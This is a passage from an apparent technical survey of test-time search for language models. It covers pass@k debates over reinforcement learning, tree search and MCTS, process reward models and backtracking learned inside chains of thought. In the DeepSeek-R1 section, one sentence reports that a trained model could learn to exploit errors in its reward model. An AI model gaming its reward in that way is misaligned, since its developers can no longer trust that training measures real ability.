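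Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the first view. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

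| Training steps | One sample | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Lucky guesses complicate such counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses per problem, matching the number of samples Yue and colleagues drew, would solve about 64% of the problems. To address this, they removed the problems that looked easiest to guess and found a similar pattern. They also read the reasoning on the hardest problems and judged that the base model had produced at least one correct chain of thought for five of six. But one of the two chains they print as examples reaches the right answer, 73, through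 two mistakes that cancel out. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduced a stricter measure in response, which counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its base model at every budget up to 1,024 samples. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) offers a different explanation for such gains. In its experiments, training greatly increased coverage when the prompt format suppressed the base model's written reasoning, but coverage did not exceed what the base model reached with reasoning switched on.

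*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) tested whether the reported crossovers were statistically sound. At the usual limits on answer length, only one of nine trained models showed a crossover that met the criterion, and that one failed after a correction for testing several models. The length limits also distorted the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit on 30.6% of its answers and its trained version on 12.2%. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two small trained models fell behind their base model, starting between 11 and 63 samples, while two larger ones showed no clear loss.

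*What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates the statistical problem. It concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model without expanding what it can do, partly because coverage with 64 samples fell from 66.7% to 63.3% after training. On a 30-question test, that drop would be one question.

Chen Yang found that the real losses came from a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 samples. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. The trained model did better on hard problems on average, but it repeatedly gave the same wrong answer on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. Such losses have little effect on single-sample accuracy but a large effect on coverage. If the chance of solving a problem in one sample falls from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of at least one success in 256 samples falls from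 92% to 2.5%.

Other experiments support the view that training can add something new. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer to shorten strings of letters with simple rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right final letter. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded the length limit. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 samples each. After reinforcement learning, the model combined rules, for instance by replacing "bae" directly with "a", and could reliably solve such problems within 16 samples. The researchers found the same effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits. The new procedures were built from rules that the base model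 already knew but almost never put together.

Results on agents that look up information support the same conclusion. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, on one category of tasks, the trained agent did slightly worse than the base agent with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but four percentage points better with 64 attempts. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, although results from sixteen attempts show little about how the base model would do with several hundred.

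Training can also give a model solutions from an outside source. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that raised accuracy with both one sample and 256, but the method used a teacher's guidance on problems the base model could barely solve or could not solve at all. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's answers widened coverage.

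Together, these experiments do not support a general rule that reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model can already do. In short training runs on mathematics, most of the gain does seem to come from making existing solutions more likely, sometimes with a small loss of coverage. But training can also lead a model to regularly combine familiar steps in ways the base model practically never did, which in practice is a new ability.

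### One in a million

Whether a model "can" solve a problem that it gets right once in a million tries depends on how many tries are affordable, how correct answers are identified and how often guessing would succeed. A 95% chance of getting at least one correct answer takes about three million samples. At the $0.0072 per attempt that Brown and colleagues paid on SWE-bench Lite, that would cost about $22,000, which is reasonable for an important proof but not for a routine bug fix. The verifier would also have to be extremely accurate. If it passed 1% of wrong answers, only about one in 10,000 accepted answers would be right.

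A success rate is evidence of ability only if it beats random guessing. One correct answer in a million samples on an AIME problem is no sign of ability, because picking one of the 1,000 possible answers at random would succeed a thousand times as often. The same rate on a long proof is strong evidence of ability, because a random generator would practically never write a correct one.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning makes models much better at recalling facts in a few tries, but that the gap between them and their base models narrows as the number of samples approaches 256. Much of the information was already in the base models' weights, though a single sample would probably not have produced it.

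Experiments of this size cannot prove that a model is unable to produce an answer. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and the experiment cannot distinguish a rate of one in a million from zero. Yue and colleagues and Chen Yang also used a common sampling setting that excludes the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some answers impossible regardless of the number of samples.

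## Tree search over partial solutions

Sampling complete answers wastes computation when an early step is wrong. In the Game of 24 experiment from *Tree of Thoughts*, about 60% of GPT-4's chains of thought could no longer lead to a correct answer after the first arithmetic operation. The model still wrote out the rest of each chain, and the next sample started from scratch. A tree search scores the partial solutions after each step and uses its next model calls to extend the most promising ones.

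### Four choices

The designer of a tree search has to decide what counts as a step, how to propose candidate steps, how to score partial solutions, and which one to expand next. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) sorts existing systems by choices like these.

A step can be one arithmetic operation, a line of code or a paragraph of reasoning. Short steps let the search catch a mistake sooner, but they make the tree deeper and require more evaluations. A step also has to contain enough for the evaluator to judge, which a single token rarely does. Wei and colleagues describe systems at the other extreme, where every node is a complete answer and each branch is a revision of it.

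To propose candidates, the scaffold can sample the next step several times or prompt the model to list several options in one call. Separate samples may repeat one another. A list avoids exact repeats, but Sharon warns that it can be less varied because models tend to fall back on a few likely ideas. Unlike a chess program, which can generate every legal move, a language model proposes only a handful of the countless possible next steps, and a second request may produce different ones.

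The evaluator can be the same model prompted for a rating, a separately trained model, or code such as a simulator. The scaffold can also use the probability the model assigned to the steps when it generated them. Evaluation is harder than verification because the evaluator must predict whether an unfinished solution can still succeed. Several systems in Sharon's survey check final answers with exact code, but they all rely on a model's estimates to score partial solutions.

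### Breadth-first, depth-first and beam search

The remaining choice is the order of expansion. **Breadth-first search** expands every partial solution at one level before it moves to the next. With five candidates per step, there are 3,125 partial solutions at the fifth level. **Beam search** keeps only the best few at each level. If it keeps five and each has five continuations, it scores at most 25 candidates per level. But it cannot go back to a partial solution it has dropped.

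**Depth-first search** follows one branch until it reaches an answer or the evaluator rejects the branch, then backtracks to the last point with an untried alternative. It can reach an answer after very few calls, but if an early choice was wrong, it may explore everything below that choice before trying another. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) calls this the initial-commitment problem.

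In the systems that Sharon surveyed, searches for short solutions usually compare alternatives level by level, while searches for longer ones tend to follow one path to its end before comparing it with others.

### The Game of 24

The Game of 24 has short solutions. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, and the player must use each exactly once. The first operation leaves three numbers, the second leaves two and the third leaves the result. Three possible openings are:

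| First operation | Numbers left | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4, then 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | Nothing that reaches 24 |

The first two rows lead to the same solution, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4), with the steps in a different order. The search can still make a bad step after a good first one. For example, if it continues from 4, 4 and 10 with 4 + 10 = 14, only 4 and 14 remain. Their sum is 18, their product 56, their difference 10 and their quotient 3.5. None of these is 24, so the evaluator should reject this branch. The step 4 × 9 = 36 is also a dead end, but this is harder to see because there are about a hundred ways to continue from it.

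In *Tree of Thoughts*, the scaffold prompted GPT-4 to list possible next operations, then to judge whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It collected three ratings for each candidate and kept the best five at each level. The test used 100 relatively hard puzzles.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% | |
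| One chain of thought | 4.0% | |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9.0% | |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | $0.13 |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree search, keeping one candidate per level | 45% | |
| Tree search, keeping five candidates per level | 74% | $0.74 |

The best-of-100 rows show coverage, so the search is most fairly compared with 49%, not 4%. That comparison is still slightly unequal, because *Tree of Thoughts* reports that the search cost 57% more than the 100 chains, although it generated slightly less text. The same money would have bought about 157 chains, but the extra 57 would probably not have closed the 25-point gap.

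A few lines of ordinary code solve every such puzzle. There are at most 36 first operations, 18 second ones and 6 third ones, so a computer can try all 3,888 sequences in a fraction of a second. The experiment is interesting because the scaffold left the arithmetic and the judgement to GPT-4, and a generic search made much better use of both than a single chain did. It provides little evidence about problems where useful steps are harder to propose or dead ends harder to recognise.

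The advantage over sampling also did not last, even on this puzzle. In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) gave the same 100 puzzles to GPT-4o-mini, a later and cheaper model. An exact check identified the unsolved puzzles, and the scaffold retried them until the budget ran out. Plain chains of thought solved 94% and did better than Tree of Thoughts within the same budget. They also led on a programming benchmark, although the researchers expect tree search to overtake them there with a larger budget.

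### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which became well known through programs that play Go, can return to branches that looked poor at first. It builds the tree through many short trials, each with four phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program repeatedly moves to the child with the highest selection score until it reaches a node that it has not expanded.
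2. **Expansion.** The language model proposes one or more next steps, which become new nodes.
3. **Evaluation.** The program scores the new nodes. In the traditional version it runs a simulation, which completes the solution quickly and scores the result. Many systems built on language models ask an evaluator to score the partial solution instead.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program adds the score and one visit to the records of every node on the path back to the root.

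The selection score has to balance branches that have done well against branches that the program has hardly tried. A common formula is UCT:

UCT = W / n + c √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of visits to the child, W is the total score from those visits, N is the number of visits to the parent, and c is a constant. The first term is the child's average score. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the child receives more visits. PUCT multiplies the bonus by a prior P, an estimate of how promising the step is compared with its siblings. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, write it as

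PUCT = W / n + c P √(ln N / n)

Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero use √N / (1 + n) in place of the square root above. Suppose a search on 4, 9, 10 and 13 has made 20 trials and c is 1:

| First operation | Visits | Average score | UCT | Prior | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 12 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.6 | **1.00** |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.31 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 2 | 0.40 | **1.62** | 0.1 | 0.52 |

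For 4 × 9 = 36, the square root of (ln 20 / 2) is 1.22. UCT adds all of this to the average of 0.40, while PUCT adds only a tenth of it. UCT therefore tries the dead end next. If that trial scores 0, the branch's average falls to 0.27 and its UCT score to 1.27, so UCT then tries 10 − 4 = 6. PUCT skips these trials and tries 13 − 9 = 4 immediately. A good prior saves trials in this way, but a bad one can stop the search from trying the right step for a long time.

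Backpropagation can also record the best score found below a node instead of the average. Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum when an exact test gives a pass or fail, since one success is enough. Averaging is safer when scores are unreliable, because the highest score may be high only by chance. Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 trials per problem as typical for mathematics.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

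Tree search depends on its evaluator at every step, while re-ranking (best-of-N selection) needs it only once, to choose among finished answers. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters. The open model CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries for the Spider and Bird benchmarks and Python programs for the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. Re-ranking scored a few complete programs and returned the highest-scoring one. The tree search, a form of MCTS, built programs a line or clause at a time and completed each candidate to score it.

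The researchers first simulated evaluators of different quality by taking true scores from the reference answers and inverting a fixed share of them. When the evaluator was at most 80% accurate, tree search did worse than re-ranking on all three benchmarks. At 90%, its results rose sharply and it began to outperform re-ranking. With a perfect evaluator, tree search reached 76.2% on Spider against 71.0% for re-ranking, but its lead on the other two benchmarks was not statistically significant.

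Part of the explanation may be that an evaluator's errors accumulate, as a model's do in a long chain of thought. Over five steps without backtracking, the right branch survives 59% of the time if the evaluator keeps it with probability 0.9 at each step, and 33% of the time if that probability is 0.8. Keeping more branches or allowing the search to return to old ones reduces the effect of these errors.

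Chen and colleagues then used real models as evaluators. On Spider, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored a right program above a wrong one 67% of the time, and 90% of the time when the scaffold ran the programs and showed it the results. Even with improved evaluators, tree search did slightly worse than re-ranking on Spider, and on Bird it took about 15 times as long. With the best evaluator for Spider, a specially trained CodeLlama, re-ranking scored 70.3% and tree search 67.5%. Re-ranking succeeded on 28 questions where tree search failed. In 17 of them, the evaluator had rated a wrong program above a right one, and in the other 11 the search had stopped before it found a right program.

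The 90% threshold comes from one generator and one kind of search, so it will not hold everywhere. The generator can also limit performance more than the evaluator does. In the Game of 24, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator lowered the success rate from 74% to 64%, while replacing GPT-4 as the generator lowered it to 31%.

*Tree of Thoughts* also includes an experiment with 20 small crosswords. The scaffold searched depth-first and abandoned a board when GPT-4 judged that some remaining clue had no possible answer. It solved four puzzles. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct boards because they contained rare words, such as "agend", which it took for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search reached correct solutions to four puzzles, including three that the pruned search had missed. But it returned only one of them as its final answer, and the share of correct words fell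 from 60% to 41.5%. Pruning therefore helped overall but put some solutions out of reach. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that once a search has pruned every route to a right answer, more computation cannot recover it.

### Process reward models

Unlike an outcome reward model, which scores a finished answer, a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so a search can use it directly to evaluate partial solutions.

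Training a reward model to score partial solutions requires many labeled steps. Labeling them by hand is slow and expensive. Math-Shepherd (2024) produces the labels automatically from problems with known answers. A language model writes several completions of a partial solution, and the label depends on how many reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, for example, the label might be 0.75. The reward model learns to predict these labels from the question and the steps so far, so it can later score problems without known answers. MCTS can supply similar labels because it already records how well the trials through each node turned out.

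Such labels measure the chance of success from a given point, not whether the last step was correct. A correct step gets a low label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model that writes the completions, and a mistaken step gets a high label if that model usually corrects the mistake.

Best-of-N sampling can pick an answer that the reward model overrates, and a search runs the same risk at every step. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse a single choice among n candidates, of which one is right. The right candidate is better than the others by Δ, and each score contains a random error with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the wrong candidates then scores above its true quality by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), while the right one gets no such boost on average. The boost outgrows the real difference when n exceeds

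n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ and about 91 when Δ is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the evaluator allows a much wider search. The estimate is conservative because a beam search keeps several candidates at each step, and more than one may be right.

Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. At its widest, the search kept four partial solutions and generated four continuations of each, giving 16 candidates per step. The researchers compared a process reward model trained with the Math-Shepherd method against perplexity, a measure based on the probability the language model assigns to its own text.

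| Model | Single sample | Width 4, process reward model | Change at width 4 with perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | About 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | −5.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | −3.9 points |

The same search raised accuracy with one evaluator but left it unchanged or lowered it with the other. These results don't show that search is a good use of computation, because the baseline is one sample rather than 16 complete answers ranked by the same reward model. The predicted decline at large widths also remains untested for the process reward model, since accuracy was still highest at the greatest width tried. Wider searches would have been slow, as a single run on one subject at width 4 already took about a week on one graphics processor.

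### Search on a fixed budget

Miyamoto and colleagues compared search with repeated sampling under a fixed limit on the tokens the language model could generate per problem. All the methods used the same process reward model and returned the highest-scoring finished answer. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest level of the MATH500 benchmark and on two years of problems from AIME, a harder competition.

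| Method | MATH500, 10,000 tokens | MATH500, 30,000 tokens | AIME, 10,000 tokens | AIME, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 39.3% | 45.0% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Standard MCTS | 33.3% | 43.0% | 3.9% | 8.9% |
| Budget-guided MCTS | 39.3% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 10.6% |

Standard MCTS may open a new branch when too few tokens are left to finish it. To avoid this, the paper's own method, budget-guided MCTS, multiplies the exploration bonus in PUCT by the fraction of the token budget that remains. As the budget runs down, it also favours deeper partial solutions and adds branches less readily.

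On MATH500, repeated sampling beat standard MCTS and roughly matched the improved version. Search did better on AIME, but the two years of AIME problems total only 60, so the gap between 5.6% and 10.6% is three problems.

The budget also leaves out the evaluator's work. Wei and colleagues propose estimating the total computation as

C ≈ 2 P_g T_g + 2 P_e T_e + C_v

where P is a model's number of weights, T is the number of tokens it processes, g and e stand for generator and evaluator, and C_v is the cost of checking the final answer. In this experiment the generator had 8 billion weights and the evaluator 7 billion. If both processed the same number of tokens, the true cost would be almost twice what the budget counts. A search calls the evaluator after every step, whereas repeated sampling calls it once per answer, so the comparison probably flatters search.

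*Policy-Guided Search* avoids most of this cost by doing without a separate evaluator. Its method, Levin tree search, always expands the partial solution with the lowest value of

depth / probability

where the probability is the one that the language model assigned to all the steps so far. A long or unlikely path has to wait while the program tries shorter or likelier ones. If the tree contains a finished answer three steps deep with a probability of 0.05, the program will reach that answer or another finished one within 3 / 0.05 = 60 expansions.

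Pendurkar and Sharon limited the number of steps each method could generate and counted each call to an evaluator as a step. With Llama 3.1 8B, Levin tree search solved 70.4% of a set of logical deduction problems, while depth-first search solved 49.0%. On a task that involved sorting five numbers, each solved 47%. They compared Levin tree search only with other tree searches, so the results don't show whether independent sampling would have done as well.

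*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) proposes another approach to fixed budgets, adding Sequential Halving to tree search for language models. With eight candidate steps and 24 trials, Sequential Halving gives one trial to each candidate, then two to each of the best four, and finally four to each of the best two.

### When search beats independent sampling

The Game of 24 figures show roughly where the savings come from. About 40% of GPT-4's chains could still reach 24 after the first operation and 4% did, so roughly one in ten of the chains that were still viable succeeded. Suppose these rates apply to every puzzle, the three operations take equal amounts of text, and an evaluator that adds no compute always recognises a bad first operation.

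| Method | Text written per success, in full chains |
|---|---|
| Always write the complete chain | 25 |
| Stop after a bad first operation | 15 |
| Find one good first operation and always restart from it | 7.5 |

Stopping early avoids writing the last two thirds of chains that can no longer succeed. Restarting from a good beginning also avoids the work of finding one again. If each evaluation takes as much computation as writing one operation, the last two figures rise to about 23 and 8. Early stopping is then hardly worthwhile, but reusing a good beginning still is, because the scaffold evaluates so few beginnings.

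The benefit of stopping early also depends on when the mistakes happen. If 95% of the chains survived the first operation and 4% still succeeded overall, stopping after a failed first operation would cut short only one chain in 20. Reusing a beginning also has a risk, because even a correct one may lead to a problem that the model can rarely finish. Keeping several beginnings reduces this risk.

Shared beginnings also save computation because the software can store the attention results for the common text and reuse them in every branch, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes. However, the branches are not independent samples, so a mistake in the shared text affects all of them.

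Search is therefore most likely to beat independent sampling when a fast, accurate check can expose early mistakes and when good partial solutions are hard to find but easy to keep once found. Formal proofs partly meet these conditions because a proof checker can reject an invalid step immediately, and systems such as AlphaProof use one in their search. But the checker doesn't show whether a valid step brings the proof closer to completion, so even these systems need some estimate of which partial proofs are promising.

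Most of these experiments used models that do not reason at length before they answer. Miyamoto and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B because its long chains of thought would have used up much of the token budget. Their results therefore do not show how much an outside search adds to a model that already tries and abandons alternatives within a single chain of thought.

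## Search carried out inside a single chain of thought

A language model can also search without a scaffold, by writing out its attempts one after another. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a chain of thought might read:

> 4 × 9 = 36 leaves 10, 13 and 36. 36 − 13 = 23, but 23 and 10 don't make 24. 36 − 10 = 26, but 26 and 13 don't either. I'll go back to 4, 9, 10 and 13. 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10. 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

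The model proposes a step, checks where it leads, abandons the branch after two failures and backtracks to the start. Backtracking only means writing the four original numbers again, because the failed attempts stay in the text. This kind of search differs from a scaffold's in three main ways:

| | Search run by a scaffold | Search inside a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides where to branch | The program, usually by a fixed rule such as five candidates per step | The model, at any point in the text |
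| Failed branches | Usually out of view, because each call contains only one branch | Stay in the context window |
| Parallel work | Many branches can run at once | Each token has to wait for the one before it |

Keeping failed branches in context can help a model choose what to try next. But they fill the context window and increase the computation needed for each new token. In one chain of 4,096 tokens, a token attends to about 2,048 earlier tokens on average, compared with about 128 in 16 separate chains of 256 tokens. The total amount of text is the same, but the long chain needs about 16 times as much computation for attention.

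### Training on written-out searches

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) taught a model to search in this way before the first reasoning models appeared. The task was Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. Twelve simple breadth-first and depth-first search programs produced 500,000 written-out searches, about 57% of which reached the target. The researchers trained one small transformer on these searches, dead ends included, and another on only the correct solutions to the same problems. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.3% of the problems, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on correct solutions.

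After further training that rewarded correct answers, the searching models solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the twelve programs could solve.

The searching model also wrote much more text per problem, so part of its lead may have come from extra computation. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison at equal compute. One model learned from depth-first searches and wrote a single chain of up to 4,096 tokens. The other learned only from correct solutions and sampled many short answers, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was right. Sampling did better on Countdown, but backtracking did better on hard Sudoku puzzles.

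On Countdown, the backtracking model learned the inefficiencies of the depth-first search it imitated. It tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the search, which solved only 57%. Making the model larger did not help. The model trained on correct solutions usually needed fewer than ten samples for the problems it solved. When Qin and colleagues shortened the training searches by leaving out one intermediate step, the backtracking model did about as well as sampling. Much of its disadvantage therefore came from writing too much.

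A Countdown solution with four numbers has three operations, whereas a hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells. Qin and colleagues think this difference in depth largely explains the opposite results. If a model had an independent 95% chance of filling each cell correctly, only about 5% of its completed boards would be right. Backtracking can repair a board with one wrong cell, whereas sampling discards it. The Sudoku model also had better training data, because the search program that produced it solved nearly every puzzle.

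Reinforcement learning raised the backtracking model's accuracy on Countdown to nearly 70% with its full 4,096 tokens, well above that of the program it had learned from. The other model reached about 42% with one attempt, but its samples became so similar that drawing more of them added little. The models were tiny, with 17 million weights for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. Qin and colleagues tested them on 200 problems per game, and answers in both games are trivial to check.

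### One long chain or many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (2025) gives theoretical and experimental evidence from graph problems that one long chain can match exponentially many short ones. To see how, suppose the route through a maze has 20 forks, and the wrong turn at each fork ends after one step. A chain that backs out of every dead end needs at most three steps per fork (one wrong, one back and one right), or 60 in total. A chain limited to 20 steps has to guess correctly at every fork, which happens about once in a million attempts.

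The long chain has this advantage only because wrong turns fail quickly. If every wrong turn led to another 20 forks before it failed, backtracking could take about as long as trying all the routes separately.

Other problems favour parallel work. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* relates the length of a chain to the number of gates in a circuit, and the number of rounds of latent thought (reasoning in a model's internal states, without written text) to the circuit's depth. To combine 1,024 cup shuffles, for example, a chain has to write 1,023 operations one by one, while latent thought can combine them in ten parallel rounds. A scaffold that runs independent branches in parallel saves time in a similar way, but it does not reduce the total work.

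Models can also backtrack without writing text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer a latent reasoning model favoured at each step of a multiple-choice question. On 32% of the questions, the model settled on one answer and later switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher on these questions, though switching may not have caused the difference, and the new answer was correct only 52% of the time. In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

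### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models learned to backtrack on ordinary mathematics and programming problems, where no search program could supply examples of backtracking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. During training, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew to thousands of tokens.

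The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The word "wait" suddenly became much more common at one point in training. In an example from the paper, the model squares an equation twice, gets a fourth-degree polynomial, then stops and starts again from the original equation.

Models released after the first reasoning models may have learned habits such as backtracking from their predecessors' output. To rule this out, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out shortly before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. The model's original training text may still have contained examples of people correcting their own mistakes, so the result doesn't show that it learned to backtrack without such examples.

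R1, the version DeepSeek developed further for general use, also searches longer on harder problems. On competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. A scaffold with a fixed number of branches would use roughly the same amount of computation on both.

### DeepSeek's attempts at tree search

Early in the project, DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search. The researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps, and an evaluator guided the search through them. They then trained both the model and the evaluator on the answers the search found, and repeated the process. They hoped the model and evaluator would improve each other, as in AlphaGo.

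*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why this did not scale. First, text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position offers moves. The researchers limited how far the search could extend each node, but the model could then get stuck in a local optimum. Second, the evaluator was hard to train, and because it guided every step, its weaknesses limited the quality of the text both models were supposed to learn from.

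Process reward models, which score individual steps, caused other problems. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and to check for correctness. Automatic labels were not always good enough, and labelling by hand was too slow on a large scale. The model being trained could also learn to exploit errors in the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this took more resources and complicated the process.

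These were failures to train a better model through search, so they are weaker evidence about using search to answer a question. The paper notes that Monte Carlo tree search can improve answers when a trained evaluator is available, and that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers. It also cautions that these failures do not show that either method cannot produce good reasoning models.

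*DeepSearch* (2025) returns to the idea by building Monte Carlo tree search into reinforcement learning. It cuts the text every 256 tokens, which avoids having to define a reasoning step. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the tree can be at most 64 steps deep. The researchers also tried steps of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens, and found that longer steps left fewer places to branch and made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

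### Has learned search replaced outside search?

The main evidence for this comes from comparing R1 with older models inside simple scaffolds. On AIME 2024, a majority vote among 64 samples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 9.3% to only 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with one chain. On 366 other competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711. A vote among 16 GPT-4o samples hardly helped, although it used more tokens than R1.

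DeepSeek attributes the gap to GPT-4o's inability to backtrack, but the two models differ in many other ways. DeepSeek-V3 is a closer comparison because it shares R1's base model. It scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, about half of R1's score, though R1's additional training may have improved more than its ability to search. Voting also misses correct answers that are rare among the samples, so it is a weak form of search outside the chain of thought.

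R1 still benefited from repeated sampling. A majority vote raised its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%, and its coverage with 64 samples was 90%. According to DeepSeek, a chain sometimes gets stuck in a wrong line of reasoning, which a new sample can avoid.

The model may also choose poor places to branch. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model write the first token of each reasoning step and a smaller model write the rest. The larger model's tokens made up 2.9% of the text but raised average accuracy by 6.2%. The researchers then built a search over words such as "wait", "so" and "then", which tend to set the direction of the next step. At each step, the program runs the model briefly with every candidate word and scores each word on how likely it is to lead to a correct answer and how much progress it makes. The search raised accuracy by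 3.5 to 4 points on average and used 22% less text. However, the part that predicts success had learned from a larger model, so some of the gain came from outside the model doing the reasoning.

### Going wider or deeper

When each node of an outside search is a complete answer, the model does all the reasoning within each node. *Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes adaptive branching search, which repeatedly chooses whether to go wider by requesting a new answer or deeper by asking the model to revise an existing one using feedback, such as the tests a program failed.

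The program keeps a probability distribution for the score that each option would produce. It draws one score at random from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. An option with good past scores often gets the highest draw, but a rarely tried option has a wide distribution, so it sometimes does. The number of branches therefore doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

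On programming contest problems, this search with GPT-4o did better than both repeated sampling and standard Monte Carlo tree search by the end of a budget of 128 calls per problem. With DeepSeek-V3, it had a clear advantage only after 64 calls. On one of three machine-learning tasks, a version of the method did slightly worse than repeated sampling.

Neither of these is a reasoning model, but Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports a test with one, OpenAI's o4-mini (2025), on ARC-AGI-2. In this task, the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The model wrote each rule as a program, and the search scored each program by the number of examples it reproduced.

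| Method, up to 250 calls | Tasks with at least one correct program |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, o4-mini | 23% |
| Adaptive branching, o4-mini | 27.5% |
| Adaptive branching, three models | Over 30% |

Outside search added something to a model that already searched within its own reasoning, but the difference between the first two rows is only about five of the 120 tasks. The scaffold also ran the programs and returned the results, which gave the search information that a plain chain of thought lacks. The three-model system scored only 19.2% when it had to choose two final answers. Newer models do far better on this benchmark, so these results don't show how much the search would add today.

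### Training a model to branch

*TSLM* (Tree-Structured Language Modeling; Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) is one of two methods from 2026 that combine learned search with parallel branches. It trains a model to list several next steps and mark each as promising, a dead end or a solution. A simple scaffold of ordinary software then copies each promising branch into a separate context and runs the branches in parallel. The model continues each one without seeing the others' later steps.

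Kim and colleagues compared this with other ways of training and running Llama-3-8B:

| Task | Correct solutions only | Whole search in one chain | Tree of Thoughts, 100 candidates | TSLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17% | 47% | 32% | 100% |
| Grid navigation, larger than in training | 33% | 81.1% | 42.7% | 91.5% |
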